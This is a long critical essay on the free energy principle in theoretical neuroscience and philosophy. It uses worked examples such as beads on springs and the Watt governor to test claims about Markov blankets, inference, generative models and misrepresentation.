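In the newer version, the belief belongs to the internal state that is most likely given the boundary. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, work this out for Gaussian densities, where the most likely state is also the average one. Each boundary state b then has an expected internal state, E[μ|b], and an expected external state, E[η|b]. The synchronization map σ takes the first to the second:

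σ(E[μ|b]) = E[η|b]

To compute σ for a given internal state, we find a boundary state whose expected internal state is the given one, then look up the expected external state for that boundary state. In Da Costa and colleagues' example, the boundary consists of the image on the retina and the direction of the eyes. Each combination of image and direction has an expected scene outside and an expected pattern of activity in the visual cortex, and σ maps the pattern to the scene.

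σ does not always exist. Suppose a cell has one receptor for sugar and one for acid, and its chemistry responds only to the sum of the two signals. A sugar signal alone and an acid signal alone then produce the same expected chemistry but go with different surroundings, and no function can map one internal state to two different external ones. The exact condition is that whenever two boundary states have the same expected internal state, they also have the same expected external state. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* keeps this condition unchanged.

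With one internal, one boundary and one external variable, the condition holds if the inside depends on the boundary at all, or trivially if neither the inside nor the outside does. With more variables, Da Costa and colleagues show that it holds with probability 1 if the dependencies between inside and boundary are drawn at random and the boundary has no more variables than the inside. They point out that the pathways from the retina compress its signal, so many retinal images lead to the same activity in the cortex. Then σ exists only if the compression discards nothing that affects the expected scene, a requirement that a real sense organ could fail.

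Given σ, the belief that an internal state encodes is a bell curve centred on σ(μ). Its width is set to that of the true posterior, which for a Gaussian density is the same at every b, so the internal state determines only the centre. σ was defined so that the belief and the posterior coincide when μ equals E[μ|b]. The divergence is then zero, and F is at its minimum with respect to μ.

Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to this version, but they call it a different proposal and raise a new worry. E[μ|b] is computed from b, so it can't contain any information that b doesn't. The actual internal state may be far from this average unless its distribution given b is sharply peaked. It is then unclear why we should say that the inside encodes the belief when the boundary already determines it.

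σ also doesn't need a Markov blanket. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, point out that in linear systems almost any variable can provide such a map between two others. For example, the hour of the morning goes with an expected number of cars on a city street and an expected temperature in a field far away. If both rise steadily through the morning, there is a function from expected traffic to expected temperature. With the hour as the "boundary", the traffic encodes a belief about the field, and the belief is correct whenever the traffic is at its average for the hour.

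### Three beads on springs

A system with three variables shows how much this kind of result can establish and how little it can imply. Consider three beads in warm water, each able to move back and forth along a line. Call their displacements from rest η, b and μ. A spring of stiffness 1 links η to b, and another links b to μ. Each bead is also attached to its own resting point, with stiffnesses of 1, 1 and 3. The precision matrix is:

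| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| μ | 0 | −1 | 4 |

The zeros in the corners make b a Markov blanket. Every bead has noise of strength 1 (Γ is the identity matrix) and there is no circulation (Q = 0), so each bead's drift comes only from the pull of its springs.

If we know b, then η has an average of b/2 and a variance of 1/2, and μ has an average of b/4 and a variance of 1/4. Since b/2 is twice b/4, σ(μ) = 2μ. The inner bead at μ therefore encodes a bell curve for the outer bead, centred on 2μ with a variance of 1/2. The divergence between two bell curves of equal variance is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, so

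F = ℑ(b) + (2μ − b/2)²

The slope of F with respect to μ is 8μ − 2b. The springs pull the inner bead at a rate of −(4μ − b), which equals −½ ∂F/∂μ. Suppose b is 4 and μ is 3. The correct belief about the outer bead is centred on 2, but the encoded one is centred on 6, and the divergence is 16. The springs pull the inner bead at a rate of 8 toward μ = 1, where the encoded belief is correct. The bead moves exactly as if it were revising its belief by gradient descent, the standard method of following a slope downhill.

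But the inner bead's position carries almost no information about the outer bead's. Their correlation is about 0.13, and their mutual information about 0.013 bits. Observing b gives about 0.145 bits about η, eleven times as much.

The two facts are compatible because one concerns the pull on the bead and the other concerns where the bead actually is. The springs always pull μ toward b/4, but the water keeps knocking it away. The target b/4 typically moves by about 0.17 as b varies, while the bead strays from its target by about 0.5. Only a tenth of the variance in μ comes from b. The table compares the belief encoded by the actual bead with two alternatives:

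| Internal state used to read off the belief | Information about η (bits) | Average divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| The expected state, b/4 | 0.145 | 0 |
| The actual state, μ | 0.013 | 1 |
| A bead glued at 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

So by the theory's own measure, the moving bead has worse beliefs than a bead that cannot move. This is because σ is the right map for the expected internal state but the wrong one for the actual state. Someone who could see only the inner bead should estimate the outer bead's position as μ/5, but σ gives 2μ, ten times as much.

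A defender could fairly object that a single bead is an unusually noisy internal part. A cell contains huge numbers of molecules, and their average can follow the membrane much more closely than one bead follows its neighbour. When it does, the actual state stays near the expected one, and σ maps it correctly. But this has to be measured in cells. It doesn't follow from having a steady state and a blanket, because the beads have both.

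The match between the drift and the slope of F is also less impressive than it looks. The system is a passive chain at thermal equilibrium, unlike a cell. The spring force and the slope of F are both proportional to the distance between μ and b/4, so they can differ only by a constant factor. The factor of one half has no significance, since it would be one third with the version of F that Da Costa and colleagues use, which includes the surprisal of the internal state. We could leave the belief out altogether, since the drift is exactly minus the slope of −ln p(b, μ), in which the outer bead does not appear. The interpretation also works equally well in reverse, with the outer bead descending the free energy of a belief about the inner one, this time with a factor of 2.

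### What a single internal variable hides

With one internal variable, μ can only move toward or away from its expected value, so moving toward it always improves the belief. With two, μ can get closer to its expected value while the belief gets worse.

With a fourth bead added to the chain, the inside consists of μ₁, linked to b, and μ₂, linked to μ₁. Springs of stiffness 1 connect neighbouring beads and attach every bead except μ₁ to its resting point. Given b, the expected internal state is μ₁ = 2b/3 and μ₂ = b/3. Da Costa and colleagues' formula then gives σ = 0.6μ₁ + 0.3μ₂.

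Suppose b is held at 0, so the correct belief is centred on 0, and the internal beads are at μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = −3. The encoded belief is then centred on −0.3. The springs pull μ₁ down at a rate of 5 and μ₂ up at a rate of 7, so the centre of the belief moves at a rate of 0.6 × (−5) + 0.3 × 7 = −0.9, further from 0. Both beads are moving to more probable positions, but the belief is getting worse. The version of F that includes the internal state's surprisal still falls, but only because the drop in surprisal outweighs the worsening of the belief.

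Inference can become less accurate for a time as a system returns to its steady state. This happens even without circulation, but circulation makes it more common. In one simulation, Da Costa and colleagues started a system from an improbable boundary state with its internal state close to the expected one, so its inference was nearly exact. Circulation then carried the system into a region where inference was inaccurate, before it relaxed to the steady state and inference became accurate again. They report that free energy (F) falls almost steadily on average but can rise for a while when circulation dominates. They attribute the overall fall to probable states having low F. A system returning to its usual states would therefore show this fall whether or not anything inside it was tracking the environment.

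The same paper extends the result to action. If we split the boundary into sensory and active states, the expected active and internal states for a given sensory state are the ones that minimize F. In a Gaussian system, this means minimizing a weighted sum of squared deviations from a set point, as an engineer's controller does. Da Costa and colleagues relate it to proportional–integral–derivative control, the method behind most industrial controllers, which corrects for the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. But the set point is just the system's average state, so the beads on their springs also fit this description, with their resting positions as the set point.

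### How often the assumptions hold

Aguilera and colleagues tested the newer argument on linear systems with noise, where they could calculate everything. Each variable decays at a rate of 1 on its own, and the variables influence each other weakly. This is close to a best case for the theory, since the steady state is Gaussian and the weak influences make it easier to separate the internal variables from the external ones.

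They first asked when a causal barrier produces a statistical blanket. To a first approximation, it always does. A more precise calculation shows a dependence between internal and external states whenever the same boundary variable influences both. If every influence has a strength of 0.1, the resulting correlation is only about 0.005, small enough to reasonably ignore. The dependence disappears in special arrangements, such as a one-way loop from external to sensory to internal to active states and back, but strengthening the influences generally makes it reappear.

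The ban on circulation is much more restrictive. The argument requires the average motion of the external states, at a given boundary state, to follow the slope of F. The formula for that average contains extra terms wherever circulation links the external states to other groups, and Aguilera and colleagues found no way to connect these terms to F. They therefore follow the 2019 version of the theory and require that no circulation link any of the four groups. Biehl and colleagues had shown that this prevents sensory states from directly influencing internal ones, and active states from directly influencing external ones. In a weakly coupled system, every other influence between groups must also be equally strong in both directions.

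This leaves a symmetric chain like the beads, in which energy can drive processes within each group but not the exchange between them. Aguilera and colleagues object that living things depend on lopsided exchanges with their environment, for instance to take in food and expel waste. They conclude that the theory's requirements hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters".

Friston and colleagues had already proposed the looser canonical form, and they suggest that rhythms such as breathing may involve the circulation it allows between internal and active states. Aguilera and colleagues reply that nobody has shown how this version leads to minimizing free energy, and that it faces similar problems. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), a defense of the principle, responds to the question of size by arguing that blankets are rare only in small systems and that "essentially all physical systems"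 have them. This claim relies on the sparse coupling conjecture, which generalizes Heins and Da Costa's argument about large systems with sparse interactions. Even if the conjecture is right, it establishes only that the blanket exists, not that the exchange between a cell and its surroundings is free of the forbidden circulation.

### Average motion and the motion of an average

The most serious objection in Aguilera and colleagues concerns two quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose we film the three beads for a long time and collect every frame in which b is 4. The inner bead's average position in these frames is 1. Its average rate of change, which is the mean of its velocity across these frames, is zero, because the bead is as likely to be above 1 and falling as below 1 and rising.

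The expected position of the inner bead is b/4, so it changes a quarter as fast as b. When b is 4, the springs pull the middle bead back at an average rate of 9, so the inner bead's expected position falls at a rate of 2.25. This differs from the inner bead's average rate of change, which is 0.

The theory's link to F comes from the first quantity, but its claim that the most likely internal state performs inference over time requires the second. Aguilera and colleagues found that a 2020 paper by Parr, Da Costa and Friston used the same symbol for both.

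A variable's average rate of change and the rate of change of its expected value can even have opposite signs. Aguilera and colleagues describe a system of two variables, y and b, that spirals into a resting point at zero. When b is 1, the expected value of y is about 0.05. The average rate of change of y is about +1.15, which suggests that y is moving away from zero, but its expected value is falling at a rate of about 0.05. They also simulated systems with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, and compared the true expected external state with one driven by the average motion. The two diverged, even with very little noise and an agent that only observed its surroundings. Under weak coupling, the quantities agreed only when there was no noise and the agent did not influence its environment.

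Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept these results as accurate and rigorous. They blame the confusion on an unfortunate choice of notation in the 2020 paper, and say the principle concerns only the average rate of change and never needed the two quantities to be equal. They also argue that σ does not turn motion along one slope into identical motion along another. A linear map can turn a field of arrows pointing at a centre into a field of arrows circling it, and the two fields have only the centre in common. In their view, the principle leaves open whether systems really minimize free energy or whether we can merely describe them as doing so.

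This reply removes the error but leaves a claim with little content. In the bead example, the average rate of change of the inner bead is zero at every value of b, as it is in any system without circulation between the groups. Probability is flat at its peak, so an internal state at its most likely value has no slope to descend. For these systems, saying that the average internal motion follows the slope of F is correct but gives no information about how the system responds to its environment. If we allow circulation between internal and active states, the average motion of the internal states need not be zero, but it consists entirely of that circulation.

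Friston and colleagues defend the appeal to averages by comparing it with standard practice in neuroscience, where researchers play a sound many times and average the recordings to see how a brain responds. As an illustration, Friston and colleagues average the internal states of Friston's simulated soup of particles around six moments. But they chose the six moments at which the pattern linking inside and outside was strongest, which favours a clear result. An experimenter decides when to play the sounds without looking at the response. More importantly, the experimenter can average over a hundred trials, while an animal that hears a predator has only its present internal state to act on. Aguilera and colleagues make a similar point about evolution. A population may on average maximize some measure of fitness, but this is little help in predicting what one organism will do next.

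### What is proved

The surviving theorem is about Gaussian densities: if σ exists, the expected internal state for each boundary state encodes the exact posterior over external states. This holds regardless of how the system moves. Da Costa and colleagues note that the process could even be fully deterministic. Stronger statements need more assumptions:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| For any system with a steady state and a blanket, some belief q(η\|μ) makes the 2013 lemma true | False, by counterexample |
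| The expected internal state encodes the exact posterior | Proved for Gaussian densities where σ exists |
| The internal drift descends the surprisal of boundary and internal states together | Proved for a steady state with a blanket, constant independent noise and no circulation |
| The internal drift always brings the encoded belief closer to the posterior, with the boundary held fixed | Follows if there is also only one internal variable and σ exists and is not zero; can fail with two |
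| The expected internal state changes over time by descending F | False in general, even for linear systems |
| The actual internal state encodes a belief close to the posterior | Requires internal fluctuations to be small enough for σ to read them correctly |

The last statement matters most for whether a cell knows anything about sugar. Deciding whether it is true requires measuring how closely the chemistry follows the membrane and how closely the membrane follows the sugar.

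## What "model" means when a system is said to embody one

"Model" can refer to three different things, so the claim that the cell embodies a model of the pond is ambiguous. It would remain ambiguous even if measurements showed that the chemistry inside the cell follows its membrane closely enough for σ to give correct results.

A biologist studying a cell in a pond may write down a probability distribution over sugar levels and receptor readings, which is a scientist's model. The cell and the pond also have a steady-state density whether or not anyone writes it down, and an observer can read the cell's behaviour as inference under that density. Writers on the free energy principle say that the cell "entails" it, so we can call it the entailed model. The cell may also contain a used model, a part that stands in for the pond and guides what the cell does. The bacterium *E. coli*, for instance,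 has a very small one. It keeps a chemical record of how much food its receptors detected over the last few seconds, and it changes direction more often when the current reading falls below that record.

| | Where it is | What would show that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist's model | On paper or in a computer | Someone wrote it down |
| Entailed model | In the joint statistics of a system and its surroundings | The system has a steady state and a boundary |
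| Used model | In a part of the system | Tampering with the part misleads the system, as a misprint in a map misleads a traveller |

A bead on a spring has an entailed model, and a physicist can write a scientist's model of it, but the bead uses neither.

### What the derivation establishes

The argument from persistence concludes that a self-maintaining system entails a model. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, define the generative model as the steady-state density over external and blanket states. They call it implicit because describing how a system moves requires only the slopes of the free energy F, so no part of the system has to calculate F or store the model. *On Bayesian Mechanics* likewise treats "being a model" as shorthand for having the statistical relations that the generative model describes.

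The generative model therefore belongs to the cell and the pond together. Two cells with identical machinery have different generative models if sugar is nearby 80 percent of the time in one cell's pond and 10 percent of the time in the other's. But two copies of a used model, such as a tide table, give the same predictions in any harbour, so a copy can be wrong about the harbour it is used in.

The inside of the cell encodes at most the belief q, which this literature also calls the recognition model. When the receptor is off, the chemistry may encode a one-third probability of sugar, but it need not encode the 80 percent or the receptor's reliability, from which a statistician would calculate that third. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, accept that the system need not directly encode the generative model.

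### "As if"

In 2025 the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff published *The Idealized Mind*, a book about scientific models of the brain. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a commentary on the book, Friston says that "model" in the free energy literature refers only to a generative model. The phrase "as if", which appears throughout that literature, marks a mathematical equivalence between describing neural activity as physics and describing the same activity as inference. Friston argues that, at a suitable scale, the activity of large populations of neurons can be described as inference exactly, not just approximately. Similarly, an astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly while treating it as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although planning a landing would also require knowing about the craters.

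Kirchhoff thinks cognitive science is full of idealizations. In *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff's: The Idealized Mind*, he compares representation and computation to the ideal gas, which does not exist but helps physicists understand gases that do. On this view, the brain does not literally compute, but models that describe it as computing can still help scientists find out what is true.

In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff accepts the point about scale but replies that the moon's motion is exactly that of a sphere only in a theoretical vacuum. Kirchhoff praises the free energy principle by comparing it to Galileo's law of equal heights, under which a ball that rolls down one side of a U-shaped hollow climbs to the same height on the other side, whatever the shape of the hollow. Real balls fall short because of friction and air resistance.

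Friston and Kirchhoff disagree less than they seem to, since each thinks the equivalence holds under stated conditions. But Galileo's law is informative because the ball gets closer to its original height as we make the track smoother. The free energy principle would need evidence that describing real brains as performing inference becomes more accurate the closer they come to meeting its conditions to be informative in the same way. Neither Friston nor Kirchhoff offers such evidence in this exchange.

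An exact equivalence also gives no reason to prefer either side. We can describe the inner bead's drift as inference, for instance, but we lose nothing by leaving inference out. An equally exact description of the drift does not mention the outer bead.

### The realist's best case

Realists about the free energy principle think it describes something organisms really do, while instrumentalists think it is only a tool for describing and predicting them. Instrumentalists typically observe that organisms do not literally calculate free energy and conclude that realism is false. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson call this inference the literalist fallacy, because realists have never claimed that good models are true in every detail. For example, no one can build the perfectly reversible heat engine that Sadi Carnot described, but engineers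 learned from it how efficient real engines can be.

This shows that realism is possible. To argue that it is true, Kirchhoff and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who suggests that a system literally performs approximate inference when its states approximate those it would have if it were computing exact inference. The system does not have to calculate with probabilities. The proposal is good because it turns the question into one about measurable states.

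The three beads show that the test needs tightening. The glued bead's belief stays close to the correct one, but the bead does nothing to keep it there. The moving bead's belief always drifts toward the correct one, but is on average further from it than the glued bead's. A realist should presumably require both closeness and a process that produces it. Even then, the test would show only that the internal states are in the right places, and a system could pass it without using those states for anything.

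### Whose map is it?

Critics accuse the theory's proponents of mistaking features of their own model for features of the organism. Van Es argues in *Living models or life modelled?* that writers on the principle confuse the models scientists use to gain knowledge with the models organisms supposedly use to get around, and that only the scientists' models are real. One reason is that if organisms' models were real, far too many things would count as having models. Another is that the mechanisms inside an organism merely vary along with its surroundings, and existed long before the social practices that make a scientist's equations a model of something.

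Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, also traces the confusion to the scientists but explains it differently. In 1910 Alfred Lotka published equations for chemicals that speed up their own production. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied and their prey had dwindled when fishing almost stopped during the First World War. What the equations described depended on how each scientist interpreted the symbols. Andrews proposes to reserve the name "free energy principle" for the bare mathematics, which has no empirical content until someone adds an interpretation. Andrews therefore shares the common suspicion that the principle is empty, but does not consider this a fault.

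Though partly an ally of van Es, Andrews objects that van Es treats an organism's generative model as though it had to be a model in the way a scientific theory is. A generative model is only a joint probability distribution, and most scientific models are not. So van Es may be right that a cell does not model the pond as a scientist does, but this does not refute the more modest statistical claim.

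Kirchhoff and colleagues reply to Andrews that the principle already comes with an interpretation. They compare the principle to a general model of sexual reproduction, which describes no particular species but is still about reproduction. They seem right about how people use the principle, since anyone who says that a cell infers its surroundings has interpreted the symbols. But Andrews is right that the interpretation then needs its own evidence, just as Volterra needed more than good mathematics to show that his equations were true of fish.

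Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston think the accusation is itself a fallacy. The scientist's map is a generative model, which covers the whole system, while the particle's map is a recognition model, which assigns beliefs about external states to internal states. They say that nobody has confused the two, since they are different distributions. On their account, the principle is a map of those parts of the world that themselves act like maps. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) makes a similar case for physics more broadly, and treats it as an advantage that the principle tracks how a model depends on the thing modeled.

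This answers one version of the charge. A meteorologist who draws a diagram of a barometer has mapped something that tracks air pressure, without mistaking the diagram for the barometer. The critics also object that the particle's "map" is only a correlation. Ramstead and colleagues reply by definition. They count anything that estimates the parameters of a probability distribution as performing inference, and say that any two coupled things estimate each other's parameters "in the following very trivial sense": the coupling makes each reflect the statistics of the other. If that is what modeling means, van Es's observation that internal mechanisms merely vary along with their surroundings remains true but is no longer an objection.

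Their second argument uses the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, a modeler chooses the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, to avoid assuming more than they support. F involves a similar trade-off, since it falls as the belief spreads out but rises as the belief puts more probability on unlikely states. Ramstead and colleagues conclude from this connection that a free energy description is the best possible model of a system, given what the observer knows, and that the distinction between map and territory blurs.

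But the optimality is a property of the observer's inference. An economist can use maximum entropy to estimate the distribution of incomes in a country without supposing that the economy infers anything. To extend the optimality to particles, the paper openly assumes what was in dispute, that particles themselves model their environments and do so optimally.

### Does the mathematics supply content?

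Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito try to use the mathematics to explain what philosophers call content, or what a state is about. They start from the philosopher Frances Egan's view that a brain state's explanatory content is the mathematical function it helps to compute. In her view, a neuroscientist who adds that the state represents, for example, the edge of a table is providing a helpful gloss, not part of the explanation.

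Ramstead and colleagues want to replace the gloss with something firmer. In their version, the function is F, it is computed by gradient descent, and the states that carry content are all the organism's internal states, including those outside the brain. Each expected internal state comes with a probability distribution over external states. One can therefore measure distances in two ways, by the shift in the statistics of the internal states and by the shift in the associated beliefs. They argue that this double geometry gives the physics a meaning without scientists having to add one. The external states need not correspond to anything real, since they are the categories the organism sorts its sensations into.

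Suntans, which the same paper discusses, are a good test case. Skin gets darker the more sun it receives, but few people would say that a tan represents the sun. Ramstead and colleagues think that their account goes beyond this kind of covariation. But a tan has the double geometry too, because each level of pigment has a corresponding probability distribution over how much sun the person has had, and one can measure the distance between two such distributions. Either the tan therefore has content, or something other than this geometry must be responsible for content in brains.

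Pezzulo and Sims (2021), in *Modelling ourselves*, explain why arguments like this rarely convince the other side. They think the principle cannot settle whether organisms have representations, but each side's reading of it shows what that side already required of a representation. People who require only that an inner state be separate from what it stands for will find representations behind every Markov blanket. Others look for a structural resemblance between internal and external states, and still others ask what the inner state is about. For example, a simulated rodent can learn which touch follows which whisker movement without having any variable for walls or holes, and it is debatable whether the rodent represents its surroundings.

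The remaining requirement, which goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, is that a system can use the inner state when the thing it stands for is absent. An agent that plans does this by running its generative model forward through actions it has not taken, using predicted observations in place of real ones. Pezzulo and Sims contrast this with two coupled pendulums, which can synchronize and can be formally described as inferring each other's motion. However, a pendulum cannot select which pendulum to synchronize with.

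They also distinguish having a model from being one. Some robots can walk without a controller because their legs are designed to suit the pull of gravity. Such a robot is a model of gravity in the sense that its body fits gravity, but it contains nothing it could consult about gravity. Planning requires having a model, so the ability to plan is a fairly clear criterion for whether a system uses one. Some animals no doubt meet this criterion. But other systems, such as the beads, have a steady state and a boundary and still cannot plan, so researchers have to look for the ability in each case.

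### What would a false belief be?

Most philosophers agree that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Unlike a footprint, a map meets this requirement, because it can show a bridge that does not exist. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito include this among the accepted requirements, and at the end of their paper they call misrepresentation an "outstanding issue". Their technical appendix defines the belief as the posterior, so the belief is always correct, its divergence from the posterior is zero, and the free energy F equals the surprisal of the blanket state.

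They suggest that F might help, because a high F means that the system's hypothesis explains its data badly. But F also rises when the data are rare. When the receptor is off and the cell encodes the correct probability of sugar, one third, F is 1.43. When the receptor is on, the correct probability is 0.95. If the cell encodes 0.5 instead, the divergence is 0.81 and the surprisal is 0.27, so F is 1.08, which is lower than when the cell's belief was correct. If any term in the formula measures error, it must be the divergence.

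In the example, the receptor is on with no sugar present 4 percent of the time. The encoded belief is still exactly right for the evidence in these cases, because it gives a 95 percent chance of sugar and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, even though we would naturally say that the cell has mistaken something else for sugar. Philosophers have long asked what makes a state about sugar when something else can also cause it. Here the state is about both possibilities, weighted by their correct probabilities.

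A belief might instead be wrong because it is a poor approximation. Suppose an organism's food is always at the left or the right end of a dish, with equal probability, and we read its internal state as a bell curve centred on the average position. The curve peaks in the middle, where there is never any food. Pezzulo and Sims report that Alex Kiefer and Hohwy proposed using the KL divergence to measure misrepresentation in cases like this. They also report Kirchhoff and Ian Robertson's objection that, over time, the divergence between prior and posterior measures covariance. That is correct, since the average of that divergence is the mutual information. But the divergence in F is between the encoded belief and the posterior, and it can be large even when the organism's internal state and its environment are closely correlated.

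But we chose to read the organism's internal state as a bell curve. Another observer could read the same state as a distribution with two peaks, and the error would disappear without any change in the organism. To attribute the error to the organism, we would need an independent reason to read its state as a bell curve, such as the organism swimming to the middle of the dish and waiting there.

Fluctuations look like a more promising source of error. When a knock from the water puts the inner bead at 3, as in the earlier example, σ gives a belief about the outer bead centred on 6 instead of 2. The theory itself specifies σ, so this error does not depend on an observer's choice of curve. But Ramstead and colleagues say that only the average internal state encodes a belief, so on their account the bead's displaced position encodes no belief, true or false.

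Even if we ignore that restriction, we still have to justify using σ. The best estimate from the inner bead alone, μ/5, would be 0.6. For the same displaced bead, σ is thus too high by 4 and μ/5 is too low by 1.4. These errors are also unlike illusions, which can recur in the same way each time, as when a traveller keeps seeing water on a hot road. The bead's errors come and go with the noise, and under σ they average out to zero for each state of the boundary.

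A changed environment can produce lasting mistakes. If the cell is moved to the pond where sugar is nearby only 10 percent of the time, its receptor is as reliable as before, but the probability that sugar is nearby when the receptor reads "on" is now one third. If the cell's chemistry still encodes 0.95, the divergence is 0.86. This is very close to what people ordinarily mean by a false belief, because the error is systematic and lasting, and the cell could correct it by learning.

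However, we get this result only if we use the old pond's statistics to interpret the cell's chemistry and the new pond's statistics to judge whether the cell is correct. In the theory, both the interpretation and the standard of correctness come from a single density. Once the cell has been in the new pond long enough to have a steady state there, we can recalculate that density, and the chemistry that used to encode 0.95 now encodes one third. The error disappears even though the cell has learned nothing. Using whole histories instead does not help if both still come from one distribution.

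To say that the cell still has its old beliefs, we need a reason why the old pond should determine what its chemistry means. One obvious reason is that natural selection or learning shaped the chemistry there. Pezzulo and Sims describe such an account, in which a trait has a function if it exists today because it gave past organisms an advantage. But a steady-state density doesn't depend on how the system came about, so this history has to come from outside the theory.

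Ramstead and colleagues connect error with survival instead. They argue that a particle with a bad recognition model will probably drift into uncharacteristic states and so cease to exist as the thing it was, like a fish out of water. This may be true of some errors, but people hold many false beliefs throughout long lives. False beliefs can even be useful. Pezzulo and Sims point out that an agent built on active inference acts by expecting that its goal has already been met. To reach for a cup, it has to expect its hand to be at the cup, and it moves the hand until the expectation comes true.

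A simulated agent can be wrong because its programmer writes the generative process that produces its sensations separately from the generative model it uses to interpret them. The programmer can make the two differ to any degree. In the derivation from persistence, a single density serves as both, so the model has nothing to differ from. Simulated agents therefore show that a model an agent uses can misrepresent the world, but they do not show that every persisting system has such a model.

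The same goes for mental illness. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston suggest that hallucinations and delusions are false inferences, in which a person infers something that is not there. Ramstead and colleagues describe the general failure as having an optimal map for the wrong territory. This is a reasonable hypothesis about patients, but it requires a patient's model to differ from the actual statistics of their world. Psychiatrists would have to find that difference by studying how patients respond to evidence, because the steady-state density of a patient and their surroundings contains only the actual statistics.

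## Whether the claim makes every object a modeler

A common objection to the free energy principle is that it applies to far too much. The objection runs roughly as follows:

1. An observer can describe anything that persists behind a boundary as inferring its surroundings.
2. Stones, pendulums and flames persist behind boundaries.
3. So an observer can describe stones, pendulums and flames as inferring their surroundings.
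4. A property that everything has cannot explain minds, or distinguish knowledge from coupling.

The last step of the objection is too strong, because a property that everything has can still explain differences between things. Everything around us has mass, but mass explains why a truck is harder to stop than a bicycle moving at the same speed, because the truck has more of it. The same reply could work for the free energy principle if it included a measure of inference that was higher for a cell than for a stone.

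We cannot compare the free energy of a cell with that of a stone, because the surprisal of a continuous quantity depends on its units. If we measure a bead's position in millimetres instead of centimetres, every probability density falls tenfold and every surprisal rises by about 2.3, although nothing about the bead has changed. The slopes of free energy are unaffected. The divergence between belief and posterior doesn't depend on units either, but newer versions of the theory define the belief as the correct posterior, so the divergence is zero for everything they cover.

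Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that the principle is just a way of extending Bayesian inference to every domain, and that the Markov blanket is the trick that makes this possible. Bayesian inference needs data, a hidden cause and an estimate of that cause. Once we draw a boundary around an object, we can call the boundary the data, the outside the cause and the inside the estimate.

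They also complain that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. The synchronization map σ illustrates the problem. To calculate what a cell's chemistry encodes about sugar, we first need to know how the chemistry and the sugar correspond. We therefore assume the cell's success in tracking sugar when we write the description, so the description can't explain that success.

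### The Watt governor

The Watt governor is a device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the rising arms partly close the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed the governor as an alternative to the digital computer for picturing how minds work, because the governor regulates the engine's speed without representing it or calculating a response.

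Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that one can nevertheless describe the governor as an active inference agent. They began with the ordinary mechanics. Let s be the angle of the arms and s₀ the angle at which the engine runs steadily under its current load. Near s₀, the engine's speed changes at the rate

−sin(s₀) (k/I) (s − s₀)

where k relates the position of the arms to the engine's turning force, and I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes of speed. If the arms are too high, the engine slows down. If we double the flywheel's inertia, it slows half as fast.

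Baltieri and colleagues then wrote down a generative model "from the perspective of a governor". In the symbols used for the cell, it is

s = η + z

η′ = −α(η − s₀) + w

In the first line, the arm angle equals a hidden state of the engine plus noise z. In the second, the hidden state returns to s₀ at a rate set by α, apart from noise w. The free energy of this model is mostly a sum of two squared errors, each weighted by its precision, which is the inverse of the variance of the corresponding noise. The first error is the gap between the arm angle and μ, the governor's estimate of the hidden state. The second is the gap between how μ changes and how the hidden state should change under the model. The governor can reduce its free energy by revising μ or by acting on the engine.

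Two assumptions make the rule for action identical to the engine equation. First, α is very large, so in the model any departure from s₀ is extremely short-lived. The estimate μ then goes to s₀ and stays there, so only action can reduce the error. Second, the precision of the arm angle equals k/I, and the effect of action on the arm angle equals sin(s₀).

The derivation is correct, but it involves very little inference. The governor's estimate stays at s₀ whatever the arm angle, so sensory input never changes it. The second assumption also implies, oddly, that fitting a heavier flywheel makes the governor's sensory input less precise, although the arm angle is as easy to read as before. Baltieri and colleagues chose the precision to make the two equations match rather than by measuring any noise.

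They acknowledge this and think that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a category mistake, because the model's noise terms describe an observer's uncertainty. They compare this mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before moving. They also point out that we could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. Because virtually any system can be described this way, they suggest that the theory may explain little about cognition, though they value it as a mathematical language that connects control theory, psychology and physics.

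The governor also shows that a system can regulate something without depending on that regulation to persist. It lasts because it is made of metal, and it would last at least as long if someone disconnected it from the engine.

Seth and colleagues accept that the governor can be described as performing inference, but say that it is a model of its environment and does not have one. They think we are justified in saying that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to testable predictions that we would not otherwise have made. That is a good test, and the governor fails it because the mechanical equations already predict everything it does.

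### The comparison with mechanics

Some defenders accept that the principle covers everything and deny that this is a defect. In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), Ramstead replies to Raja and colleagues that their argument is valid but rests on the false premise that some systems lack Markov blankets. He says nearly all large systems have them, at least approximately. If he is right, the complaint that the principle is not general fails, but the complaint that it is too general becomes stronger, since a stone is a large system.

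*A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* likewise applies the principle to any particle, person or population around which one can draw a boundary. In it, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston call the inference a "useful explanatory fiction". They concede that replacing surprisal with free energy is "seemingly vacuous", because they stipulate that the added divergence is zero. They defend the step as the basis of a method in which an observer looks for the generative model that best explains how a thing behaves.

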